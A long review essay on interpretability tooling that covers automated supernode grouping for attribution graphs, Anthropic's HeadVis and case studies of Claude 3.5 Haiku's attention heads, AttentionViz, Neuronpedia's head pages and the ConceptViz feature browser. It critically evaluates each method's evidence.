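Even a pruned attribution graph is hard to read. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used circuit-tracer to make graphs for Gemma-2-2B. At a node threshold of 0.7, the graphs still contained about 585 features. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 leaves 40 to 80 features but discards more of the explanation.

Many of the remaining features are near-duplicates. Several may respond to Texas, in different layers or on different tokens, so the single step from Dallas to Texas can appear as dozens of edges. Researchers make the graph readable by merging such features into supernodes, which takes one to two hours per graph.

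### What the annotator decides

An annotator must first decide how far to trust a feature's examples. In their Dallas graph, Patel and colleagues found a feature that responds to "capital" in passages about loans and capital markets. It is active because the prompt contains the word, although the prompt means a city. An annotator can put it in a "capital" group because of the prompt, or leave it out because of the examples. Birardi writes in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) that Anthropic's researchers keep some polysemantic features in a supernode for the one meaning that fits the prompt. This is reasonable because the other meanings may not affect the answer, but it lets the prompt influence how people read the evidence.

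The annotator also has to decide what counts as the same role. A feature that responds to "Texas" has a different role from one that makes the model more likely to write "Texas" next, even if both have "Texas" in their labels. The annotator could group features for Oklahoma and Louisiana together as neighbouring states, or separate them as competing answers.

Finally, grouping requires leaving out most of the graph. In 15 graphs that people annotated for circuit-tracer, they grouped an average of 34 features into six or seven supernodes, or about 6% of the features in a graph of 585.

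These choices make it easy for annotators to produce the graph they expect. Someone who believes the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin can look for Texas features, pin them and stop. An intervention may then confirm that those features matter, but it will not reveal a second route that the annotator left out.

The adjusted Rand index can measure how often two people annotating the same graph independently put the same pairs of features together. It corrects for chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. Birardi uses it to compare a set of rules with a clustering algorithm, but not to compare people. Birardi also writes that different researchers produce inconsistent categories when working manually, but gives no figure. None of the three papers on automation discussed here measures agreement between human annotators, so they don't show how much a published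 diagram depends on who drew it.

### Three kinds of evidence for a group

The three papers automate the grouping using different information. Birardi's method, probe prompting, tests how features behave on new prompts:

1. The program keeps the most influential features until they account for 95% of the total influence, usually 200 to 700 of them.
2. A language model receives a list of concepts that the graph should contain and writes four or five short prompts about them, worded much like the original.
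3. The program records where each feature is most active in each prompt.
4. Fixed rules assign each feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the prompts is a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words such as "is" is usually a "say X" feature. Activation spread over the whole sentence indicates a relationship, and most other features represent concepts.
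5. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

For example, one layer-11 feature peaks on "is" just before a company's founder should be named. The program searches up to seven tokens ahead for a content word and names the feature "say founder". Users can trace any assignment back to a rule, but the rules depend on a list of 87 English function words and failed on a French prompt until Birardi added French function words. Step 2 also builds in the expected explanation before the program has measured anything.

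Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by what activates them and what they do to the output. They use the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, but the method would also work with features. They object that top examples and promoted tokens describe a neuron only at the token where it is active, although it may depend on much earlier words and affect much later ones. They therefore give each neuron an "attribution profile" with two lists of numbers for each prompt:

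$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = f\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_j}{\partial f}$$

$f$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$, and $\text{logit}_j$ is the score of candidate output $j$. The first list estimates how much of the activation comes from each input token, and the second estimates how much the neuron adds to each candidate output's score.

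To compare two neurons, Arora and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $b$. They set negative values to zero and combine the two with the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. Suppose two neurons both depend on "Dallas", so $a = 0.9$, but their effects have little in common, so $b = 0.1$. The ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $b$ and the score are both zero.

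The researchers average this score over all prompts in which both neurons appear and pass the averages to a clustering algorithm. They choose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for a set of questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pair of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method. But the groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for more distinct groups, was 0.19. Language models then describe what activates each group and what it promotes, and condense the two descriptions into a label.

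Patel and colleagues use a much simpler pipeline. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature from five top examples and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. The model then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, sorts the rest in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. It receives no information about layers, token positions or edges. A small graph costs about 5 cents to process, and one with 585 features costs about 60 cents.

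GPT-5 mini could also easily group nodes to fit the expected explanation. It is given the prompt when it describes features, and both the prompt and the model's three most likely outputs when it groups them. Patel and colleagues instruct it to base group names only on the descriptions, but also to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's chain of reasoning. Groups that reflect a surprising mechanism may well lack that connection and be dropped.

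The main test used 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", half about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others, the pruned graph contained the relevant features but the pipeline didn't group them, and in the last, the graph contained no such features. This is a good result for such an inexpensive method, but GPT-5 mini can probably identify Birmingham's state without the graph, so it could name the step with very little evidence from it. It is encouraging that the pipeline didn't invent a group in the one case without suitable features. A proper test would remove the state features from many more graphs and check whether the pipeline still produces the group.

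### Machine groups against human ones

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with the human ones on the 15 circuit-tracer graphs. For each group, a language model wrote one description from the descriptions of its members. Another model call then had to use it to find the one member among ten features, or the five matching passages among ten:

| Groups | Found the member feature | Found the matching passages |
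|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Machine, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Machine, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The feature test probably favours the machine. GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses, whereas people could also consider a feature's position in the graph. The test also takes its nine wrong options from ungrouped features. People group few features, so the ones they leave out may include some that fit the description just as well. The full pipeline groups about 207 features per graph, which leaves fewer plausible wrong options. On passages, people and the machine did nearly equally well.

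These scores do not measure whether the machine and the people made the same groups, and in some published examples the groups differ noticeably. On a prompt asking for the season after spring, the pipeline made a "say summer" group, while the human annotator made a broader one for seasons and times of year. For an analogy between countries and languages, the pipeline separated countries, nationalities and language names, which the human grouping had merged into broader categories. These choices suggest different levels of detail in what the model does, but neither is wrong.

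Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions separately from the grouping. An expert and a language model each described eight groups that people had selected for the Dallas question. Scored on the groups' profiles with OpenAI's method, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, while the model's averaged 0.77 and 0.81. The model had an advantage because the comparison used the best of its 20 attempts.

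The labels also change between their tables. Cluster 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another. The "not" marks a group that suppresses those outputs. Cluster 0 appears both as "western state capitals" and as "Montana capitals". Readers who each saw only one table would reasonably form different ideas of what the same neurons do.

### Coherent groups can miss the mechanism

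Arithmetic is a harder test of what the scores mean, because Anthropic had already found that its model adds numbers by two parallel routes, one that computes the exact last digit and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts. For "114+405=", it produced groups such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens". A language model judged that only 12 of the 1,885 groups across all the prompts named any arithmetic mechanism.

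On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still passed the interpretability tests, scoring 87% on features and 70% on passages. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. For example, a group of plus-sign features is coherent but doesn't explain how the model adds.

Birardi's original evaluation has a related weakness. On five prompts, features grouped by probe prompting peaked on the same token more consistently than features clustered by cosine similarity (0.425 against 0.183), but this is roughly what one would expect because the grouping rules used peak tokens. The selected features also had an average completeness score of 0.83, but completeness depends on which features a user pins, so shuffling them among the groups would not change it.

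### What interventions add

In a June 2026 revision, Birardi tested the groups on Gemma by trying to swap one answer for another. To change Indianapolis to Saint Paul, for instance, the program turns down the groups for Indiana and its capital and strengthens those for Minnesota. As a control, it does the same with random features, matched for number and layer but drawn from outside the named groups. The table gives the results with all three groups (the entity in the question, the intermediate step and the answer) and fixed strengths:

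| Prompts about | Old answer disappears: named groups | Old answer disappears: random | New answer appears: named groups | New answer appears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Random features removed the old answer very often, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the named groups. Removing an answer is therefore weak evidence that a group is labeled correctly, at least with changes this large. Producing a specific new answer is stronger evidence because it is much harder to do by accident.

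Success with the named groups rose to 72.8% for states and 77.8% for books when Birardi could choose among seven combinations of groups and several strengths for each swap. A control using the most influential features, with the same total influence, reached only 4.2% and 4.4%, but it could vary only the strength. The exact rates also need some caution. For random features on US states, one row reports 4.6% success per attempt, while another reports 0.7% for the best of several attempts on each swap. The second rate should be at least as high as the first.

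The Dallas prompt offers the only direct comparison with human groups, because one person's annotated graph is public. Birardi started from questions about the other 49 states and tried to turn the answer into "Austin":

| Features strengthened | Starting states that worked | Average number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Machine groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
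| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The control in the last row had the same seven combinations available as the human groups, so extra attempts alone don't explain the human result. An earlier version of the control mistakenly gave the influential features the machine's labels, and the top 100 then worked for 69% of states instead of 12%. Choosing features by label evidently makes a large difference.

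The human groups did almost as well with about one twenty-fourth as many features, so a successful swap doesn't show that every feature in a group belongs there. The machine groups may contain dozens of unnecessary features. Checking this would require removing features and seeing whether the effect changes. The comparison also covers only one target prompt, and every condition used the machine's groups to turn down the original state.

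The other two papers report simpler interventions. When Patel and colleagues switched off the group for the intermediate state or country, the correct answer became less likely, and when they doubled the group's activation, it became more likely. They describe no control with random features. When Arora and colleagues switched off the neurons labelled "capital city first token", Llama's answer to the Dallas question changed from "Austin" to "Texas". That change fits the label better than a drop in probability alone would.

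They also studied a case without a well-known answer, a prompt that sometimes made Llama give dangerous advice about medication. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised the rate of harmful replies from 28% to 88%, and doubling 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. These effects are large, but switching off the "pills" neurons also raised the rate of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%, and the comparison was with other clusters instead of random neurons. Few annotators would have expected the word "ridiculous" to matter, so the result is stronger evidence for automated grouping than another success on the Dallas prompt would be.

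### A thousand graphs, two finds

Annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues can do it for about $50, or 5 cents per graph. They tried this with Wikipedia passages cut off at points where Gemma predicted the next word correctly, but with a probability of at most 80%.

A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria: hidden intermediate steps, competing computations, abstraction, unexpected mechanisms and anything else of interest. Patel and colleagues used the ratings to pick ten graphs for human review and found two of them interesting.

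In one, Gemma continues "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and then "of the Flathead River". The graph contains groups for rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common kind of river name, so the groups may simply reflect the meaning of the next word. Steering them, as Anthropic did with planned rhymes, could help show which explanation is right.

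In the other example, Gemma has to complete the name of an Academy Award after "Best". The graph has separate groups for animation, documentaries and films, which suggests that the model was representing several categories at once.

The trial shows that a search on this scale is affordable, but not that GPT-5.4 chooses graphs well. Patel and colleagues do not report reviewing ten random graphs for comparison, which might also have included two interesting ones. They also do not estimate how many good graphs the model rejected. GPT-5.4 saw group names and sample feature descriptions but not the edges, so it had to guess whether a hidden concept contributed to the answer.

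### Checking a proposed account

With automatic grouping, users start with a labelled diagram instead of ending with one, and their job is to find its errors. They can already check the groups in the diagram with circuit-tracer's feature pane and Neuronpedia's steering.

Omissions are harder to check, because a user who sees only the finished diagram has no reason to look at the features left out of its groups. On the capitals prompts, the pipeline of Patel and colleagues left 40% of the features in the pruned graphs ungrouped. An interface for checking should list these features by influence and give the reason for leaving each one out. It could also let the user hide the prompt and the answer, so that they can judge a label before knowing which explanation it is supposed to fit.

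Birardi's online demo includes some human review. Users upload a graph, choose how much of it to keep, and edit the proposed concepts before the program writes its test prompts. They can then open the resulting groups in Neuronpedia. However, users make these judgements before there are any measurements that could contradict their expectations, which is when those expectations can do the most harm.

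Players of Neuronpedia's guessing game worried that seeing earlier explanations would bias their own, and a complete diagram could bias users more. None of the three papers tests whether people notice mistakes in a proposed grouping. Researchers could test this by changing a few labels and removing a few groups in finished diagrams, then counting how many of these errors users catch.

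## HeadVis: browsing attention heads across a dataset

When Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, they named the attention heads involved after the job each did in that prompt, but they don't generally expect a head to do only that job on other text. To find out what else a head does, a researcher needs something like a feature dashboard for heads, with examples from a whole dataset. Anthropic published such a tool, HeadVis, on 4 May 2026. Luger and colleagues explain how it works and use it on four of Haiku's heads.

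*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), an earlier study of Haiku, shows why heads are worth checking on a wider range of text. It examines how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Some of the heads involved attend from each newline to the previous one. On more varied text, these heads sometimes attended instead to "@@", a marker used in git diffs, which list changes to code. This led the researchers to insert "@@" into ordinary prose, where the heads also attended to it and the model's newline prediction was disrupted. They tried 180 character pairs in the same positions, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters.

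### Why heads are harder to display than features

A page can show a feature's behaviour by colouring the text, because a feature has one activation per token, but a head has a weight for every pair of tokens. On a 1,000-token passage, a feature has 1,000 activations and a head has 500,500 weights, even excluding pairs that point to later tokens. The page also has to show both where the head attends (QK) and what it copies (OV), because the second can't be inferred from the first.

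The hardest problem is that a head's output can point in many directions. A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation, but a head multiplies the vector at the attended token by a matrix, so its output can point in up to 64 independent directions in GPT-2. Suppose a head writes $(1, 0)$ when it joins the two parts of a year and $(0, 1)$ when it joins the two parts of a long word. Later layers can distinguish the two cases from this head's output alone. If a neuron responded to both, it would write the same vector each time, and later layers would need other neurons to distinguish them. Researchers call this kind of sharing superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, which a neuron cannot.

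The QK half can be just as varied. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary" again. The heads that find "Sue" use two matches. "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles matches itself. The mixed pairs contribute little. With invented values, the interactions look like this, with query features as rows and key features as columns:

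$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A head that measured a single property on each side would multiply one number by another, so it could not raise the score for both matches and leave the mixed pairs at zero. This head's interactions have a rank of at least 2, meaning it compares at least two properties at once, so one short label would not fully describe it.

### From a scatter plot to a rhyme

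HeadVis opens with a scatter plot in which every point is a head. The user chooses what the axes and colours stand for, such as the head's layer or one of several metrics. Heads at the extreme of a metric often do something a person can interpret. One metric is the induction score, computed on ordinary text instead of Nanda's repeated random tokens:

$$\text{induction score} = \text{average of } \alpha_{ij} \text{ over all pairs where } \text{token}_{j-1} = \text{token}_i$$

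Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to an earlier token $j$. The score is high if the head usually attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In Haiku, such heads occur at every depth. The early ones often copy literally. Those in the middle layers match more loosely, so the score underrates them because it counts only exact repeats.

Clicking on a head brings up passages from the dataset, grouped by the highest attention weight in each. The open version has ten groups, from strongest to weakest, so the user isn't limited to top examples. Each token's colour shows the largest weight it gives to any other token, and pressing "t" switches to the largest weight it receives. This reduces the attention between pairs of tokens to one number per token, so the passage reads much like one on a feature dashboard. Hovering over a token shows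 which tokens it attends to. The open version leaves the first token out of the colouring, which keeps "null attention" from dominating the colours.

For one middle-layer head, the most strongly coloured word in a poem was "gleam". The word had not appeared before, so literal induction could not explain the colour. Hovering showed that "gleam" attends to the newline after "dream".

In the next view, HeadVis takes the token pairs for which the head writes the largest vectors and collects the query, key and output vectors for each pair. It plots each of the three sets using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Separate clusters suggest that the head does several things. Luger and colleagues treat these plots as a source of guesses, because a large difference in a plot may have no effect on attention, and an important difference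 may lie in a direction that the plot leaves out.

Finally, the user can examine why the head attended from one token to another. QK attributions, which use Kamath and colleagues' method, split the attention score into pairs of features. For "gleam" and the newline, the top pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. OV attributions pair features at the attended token with features that the head writes. The top pair here linked "current token is a newline" to "say a newline", as in literal copying. The head is therefore flexible only in how it finds a match. CircuitsVis could have shown the link between "gleam" and the newline, but not that the link depended on sound.

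Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, family relations such as aunt and uncle, or the first items of two lists. The features come from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features shared between layers. Any error in a feature's label carries over to the explanation of the head.

### One head with three jobs

The second case is one of the heads that measure line width. Its examples in HeadVis showed three behaviours:

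| Behaviour | Example | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | "1776", split into "1" and "776" | "776" | "1" |
| Long words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
| Line width | Text with line breaks | A newline | An earlier newline |

Three behaviours account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. To check whether the head treats them differently, they coloured the points in the PCA plots using simple token rules that did not depend on the plots. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A stronger test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this yet. The plots include only pairs with a large output, so a weaker fourth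 behaviour could be missing.

QK attributions for individual examples suggested that the head covers every year from 1000 to 1999, because they matched "current token is 1" with a feature for the particular three digits that followed. Luger and colleagues then tried each year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only up to 1986. They offer no explanation for the limit. The label "years from 1000 to 1999" would be wrong for only 13 of the 1,000 years, so someone who checked ten years at random would miss the mistake about 88% of the time ($0.987^{10} \approx 0.88$).

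Researchers only partly understand even the behaviour they had studied beforehand. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the model may estimate the width from the longest line so far, or from an average weighted towards recent lines.

### The answer-selection head

The head that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions was harder to interpret. None of its top examples were multiple-choice questions, which are rare in the dataset. These examples gave only a vague idea of what the head does, and all three PCA plots showed a single cloud.

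Luger and colleagues made progress only when they used attributions. They compared a multiple-choice question, a function for classifying sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head attended from a token where the model was about to produce some content to a token whose features marked that content as relevant, then copied information from that token. They suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier material by identifying what is about to come up.

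But the three examples used entirely different features, so the head might have many jobs that merely look alike. Luger and colleagues passed the direction of the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. Suppose one feature has the direction $(1, 1)$ and another $(1, -1)$. Their dot product is 0, so they are unrelated in the residual stream. If the key matrix keeps only the first entry, both become 1, and the head treats them identically. The researchers found this merging in the real head, where features for several kinds of relevant content landed close together. When they ran the same analysis on a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

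The HeadVis paper suggests, without full confidence, that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour. It examines only a few examples and gives no description precise enough to test on the rest. The description "attends to relevant content" is so loose that almost any useful copying would fit it.

### The head that avoids matching pairs

HeadVis can also list the tokens that give or receive the most attention on average. For the fourth head, both lists were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. In an example about basketball, the head attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. This contradicts the natural guess from the lists that the head connects a team with its players.

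Luger and colleagues tested the head by typing in their own sentences. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each saying that five cities are in the same country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected from picking a city at random.

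They traced the effect to the head's query and key vectors. After subtracting the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the relation. The foreign city seems to win mainly because the others lose. Suppose the four matching cities each score −3 and the foreign city 0. Leaving aside the other words, the softmax gives the foreign city

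$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + 4e^{-3}} \approx 83\%$$

of the attention, even though nothing about it attracted the head. A user who looked at the QK attributions for only the winning pair could miss this.

Ordinary text was much messier than the test sentences. Some examples weren't about places, and others linked places in the same region. In one, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in the unrelated phrase "a real laugh". QK attributions showed that a feature for Zambia was active on "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues ranked all the heads by their attention from "a" to that name and found an earlier head that copies Zambian features onto "a". The token display could not have explained the link, because the important information was in the features at "a", not in the word itself.

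When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia, it was 0.10. These results fit the idea that the head suppresses matches, but the drop from 0.87 exaggerates the effect, because the median across the other 51 African countries was only 0.27. They believe they have found only part of what the head does with places.

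The cases also leave open whether a head is the right unit to display. Existing methods for breaking attention into sparse features give each feature a single output direction. These methods could separate the line-width head's three jobs, but they would split a general copying behaviour into many features according to what is copied. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

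### AttentionViz put queries and keys on one map

Three years earlier, Catherine Yeh and colleagues at Harvard had built *AttentionViz* to show heads across many texts. Luger and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier tool to HeadVis. Yeh's team first interviewed five machine learning researchers, four PhD students and a professor, and derived three goals from the interviews: understanding how attention affects a model's behaviour, comparing heads, and finding anomalies. They then listed four tasks for the tool and tied each to the goals, as Strobelt and colleagues had done for LSTMVis.

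AttentionViz plots the queries and keys from many sentences together, so that tokens with strong attention between them tend to be close. This needs some preparation, because a head's queries and keys may lie far apart even when attention is strong. Yeh and colleagues adjust them in two ways that leave attention unchanged. They add the same vector $v$ to every key $k_j$, which raises all the scores for a query $q$ by the same amount:

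$$\mathrm{softmax}_j(q \cdot (k_j + v)) = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v) = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q \cdot k_j)$$

Attention weights depend only on the differences between a query's scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same weights, 73% and 27%, as scores of 7 and 6. A vector $v$ can therefore be added to every key without changing the weights, and it is chosen so that the queries and keys have the same centre. Every query is also multiplied by a number $c$ and every key divided by it, which doesn't change the dot products. The value of $c$ is chosen so that distance reflects attention as closely as possible for nearby points. The mean rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be ideal.

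The program then reduces the vectors to two or three dimensions and shows all 144 heads in a grid. Some plots have recognisable shapes. In layer 3 of BERT, the plots of heads that attend to the next token were spirals. Heads whose queries and keys overlap usually attend from a token to itself or its copies. In some later layers, queries and keys formed stacked bands, but only with a dataset of sentence pairs. HeadVis users find heads with existing metrics, whereas AttentionViz users can notice an odd shape and discover a pattern that has no metric.

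However, the grid shows only the QK half. Yeh and colleagues did not know how to fit value vectors into the same plot and left them for later work. Each plot for a language model covers just 200 sentences, or about 10,000 queries and keys. Preparing one dataset took about three hours on an A100 GPU.

Yeh and colleagues held a second round of interviews with two of the original five researchers and two new ones. They demonstrated the tool, shared some findings and asked for comments. Several experts found the view of all heads most valuable. Two noticed on their own that many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token. One expert liked the spirals but worried about the distortion from flattening the vectors, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Another thought that showing every head and option might overwhelm people.

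The experts also wanted to run new text, see how heads in different layers connect, and test hypotheses. HeadVis supported all three when Anthropic used it internally, which suggests the interviews identified lasting needs. The interviews are weaker evidence about whether AttentionViz works, because comments after a guided demonstration don't show whether people reach correct conclusions on their own. Luger and colleagues report no interviews or user study for HeadVis, but they checked their interpretations more thoroughly by changing the input and measuring the head's response. Their claims about individual heads are therefore better supported than most made with AttentionViz.

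### The open release and Neuronpedia's version

Anthropic publicly released only part of the code it used for HeadVis. The repository includes a working display, but the programs that prepare the data and answer live requests are mostly outlines. Luger and colleagues suggest giving these files to Claude to fill in the missing code for a particular model. Once the data is ready, the display works without a server. Anthropic doesn't maintain the repository. It also put two demonstrations online, one with all the heads of Gemma 3 1B and one with a selection of Haiku's heads.

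The release lacks several features, including typing in new text and ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. Both were essential for the fourth case study, and without them Luger and colleagues might have found only a list of place names. The server outline includes a function for new text, so users can add the first feature themselves. To get QK and OV attributions, they also need an SAE or transcoder for their model.

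Neuronpedia has made the basic views much easier to use. On 9 June, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. A "Head Finder" lists the top heads on a chosen metric. The page for Llama 3.3 70B offers four metrics: induction, attention to the previous token, attention to the token itself, and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

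Lin and Chanin used the finder to pick out an induction head from the 192 heads of Qwen 3.5 0.8B. In a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", orange lines show where each token attends, and grey lines show which later tokens attend to it. Every head has its own web address, and users can embed its page in another site or download the data.

The launch announcement mentions metrics, top tokens and attention distributions, but not feature attributions. A visitor could therefore identify a literal induction head, or notice that a head handles both years and newlines, but would struggle to interpret a head like the answer-selection head.

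Lin and Chanin took the examples for all 37 models from one version of the Pile that excludes copyrighted material. This makes the models easier to compare, but the Pile dates from before chat assistants became common. Luger and colleagues would like to see HeadVis used on long conversations, for example to study how a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) continues to guide a model's replies. Heads that matter mainly for following a system prompt may look unremarkable in the Pile.

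## Feature browsers built by visualization researchers

While Anthropic and Neuronpedia were extending feature dashboards to attention heads, visualization and human-computer interaction researchers were building their own browsers for SAE features. Some could skip training SAEs and collecting examples because Neuronpedia's data is public. The most elaborate of these browsers is ConceptViz, which Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University published in September 2025.

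### ConceptViz: from a word to a tested feature

Li and colleagues argue that existing dashboards, including Neuronpedia's, let people browse features but lack "systematic workflows to connect conceptual analysis with concrete model behaviors". The criticism is fairer about guidance than about functions, since Neuronpedia already offered search by explanation, testing on new text, and steering. Its visitors do have to work out for themselves which of a model's SAEs to look in, what to do next, and what would show that an explanation is wrong. Their tool, ConceptViz, also depends on Neuronpedia for its explanations and example passages.

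The design supports six tasks in three phases, and each task has its own view:

| Phase | Task | View |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Word the concept so that a search can find it | Concept Query shows how well explanations match, and GPT-4o suggests better wordings |
| Identification | Choose an SAE | SAE Discovery ranks the SAEs of all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b |
| Interpretation | See how the SAE's features relate to each other | Feature Explorer is a map of all 16,384 features |
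| Interpretation | Check a feature's explanation | Feature Details compares the explanation with passages and promoted tokens |
| Validation | Test the feature on new text | Input Activation shows the feature's activation on each token |
| Validation | Test whether the feature affects the output | Output Steering shows completions at several strengths side by side |

Li and colleagues derived these tasks from a literature review and from trying existing tools. Strobelt's team interviewed future users before designing LSTMVis, but Li and colleagues did not, so the tasks are the developers' own view of what researchers need.

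The search compares meanings. An OpenAI model turns the user's query and every feature's explanation into vectors of 3,072 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. To recommend an SAE, ConceptViz finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 explanations closest to the query across all layers. Each time, it ranks the SAEs by how many of those explanations belong to them, and then it averages the three ranks:

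$$\text{AvgRank}(\text{SAE}_i) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{K\in\{10,\,100,\,1000\}} \text{Rank}(\text{SAE}_i,\ \text{Top-}K)$$

Suppose the SAE for layer 4 comes first among the top 10, third among the top 100 and second among the top 1,000. Its average rank of 2 beats the average of about 2.7 for an SAE that comes sixth, first and first. Averaging makes it harder for an SAE to rank highly because of a few lucky matches or many loose ones. But the ranking is based on counting explanations, without testing any features, so a layer with ten near-duplicate plant features can outrank one with a single better feature.

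After choosing an SAE, the user sees its features on a map. ConceptViz groups the features' explanations into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user has zoomed in, and labels each cluster with five words. A word scores highly if it is frequent in that cluster and absent from most others. Its score is its frequency in the cluster multiplied by $\log(C/c)$, where $C$ is the number of clusters and $c$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every cluster, as "references" might, scores $\log 1 = 0$ and never becomes a label.

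The most original view, in Feature Details, ranks sample passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how close their meaning is to the explanation, then plots one ranking against the other. If the explanation is good, the two rankings should roughly agree and the points should lie near a diagonal. A passage with high activation but a distant meaning suggests that the explanation leaves something out, while one with a close meaning but low activation suggests that the explanation is too broad. On an ordinary dashboard, the user has to notice such exceptions while reading through the examples.

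### Plants, factories and superheroes

In one of the paper's two examples, an expert searches for "plant" and accepts a suggested rewording about cultivation and agriculture. The early layers match best, so the expert chooses the SAE for layer 4. The expert then zooms in on the map from a scientific region to an environmental cluster and finds feature 983, explained as "references to plants and plant-related topics". Its linked tokens include "plant", "plants" and "planted".

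One point in the plot has high activation but a meaning far from the explanation. The expert opens the passage and finds that "plant" means a factory there, so the feature seems to respond mainly to the word itself. The plot is useful here because the factory passage could easily have gone unnoticed in a list of gardening examples.

The expert then steers the model on a prompt about walking into the most beautiful garden in the world. Strengthening the feature produces more text about plants, and suppressing it shifts the text towards surroundings and emotions. The test confirms that the feature affects the output, but a garden prompt is likely to produce botanical words anyway. A prompt about a car manufacturer would have been more informative. If strengthening the feature there produced text about assembly lines, the feature would promote the word in either sense. If it produced text about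 flowers, the botanical meaning would matter more than the factory passage suggested.

In the second example, feature 6610 in layer 11 responds to superhero names. The expert selects names such as "Superman" and "Batman" and asks which other features are active on them. Feature 12945 is one of these, but the passages that activate it most have nothing in common. Feature 9638, close to 6610 on the map, responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or to Sun Wukong, the monkey king of Chinese legend. The expert concludes that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises. The evidence supports the conclusion about 9638, but the one about 6610 depends on whether that feature responds to Hercules, which Li and colleagues don't mention.

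### What twelve students thought of it

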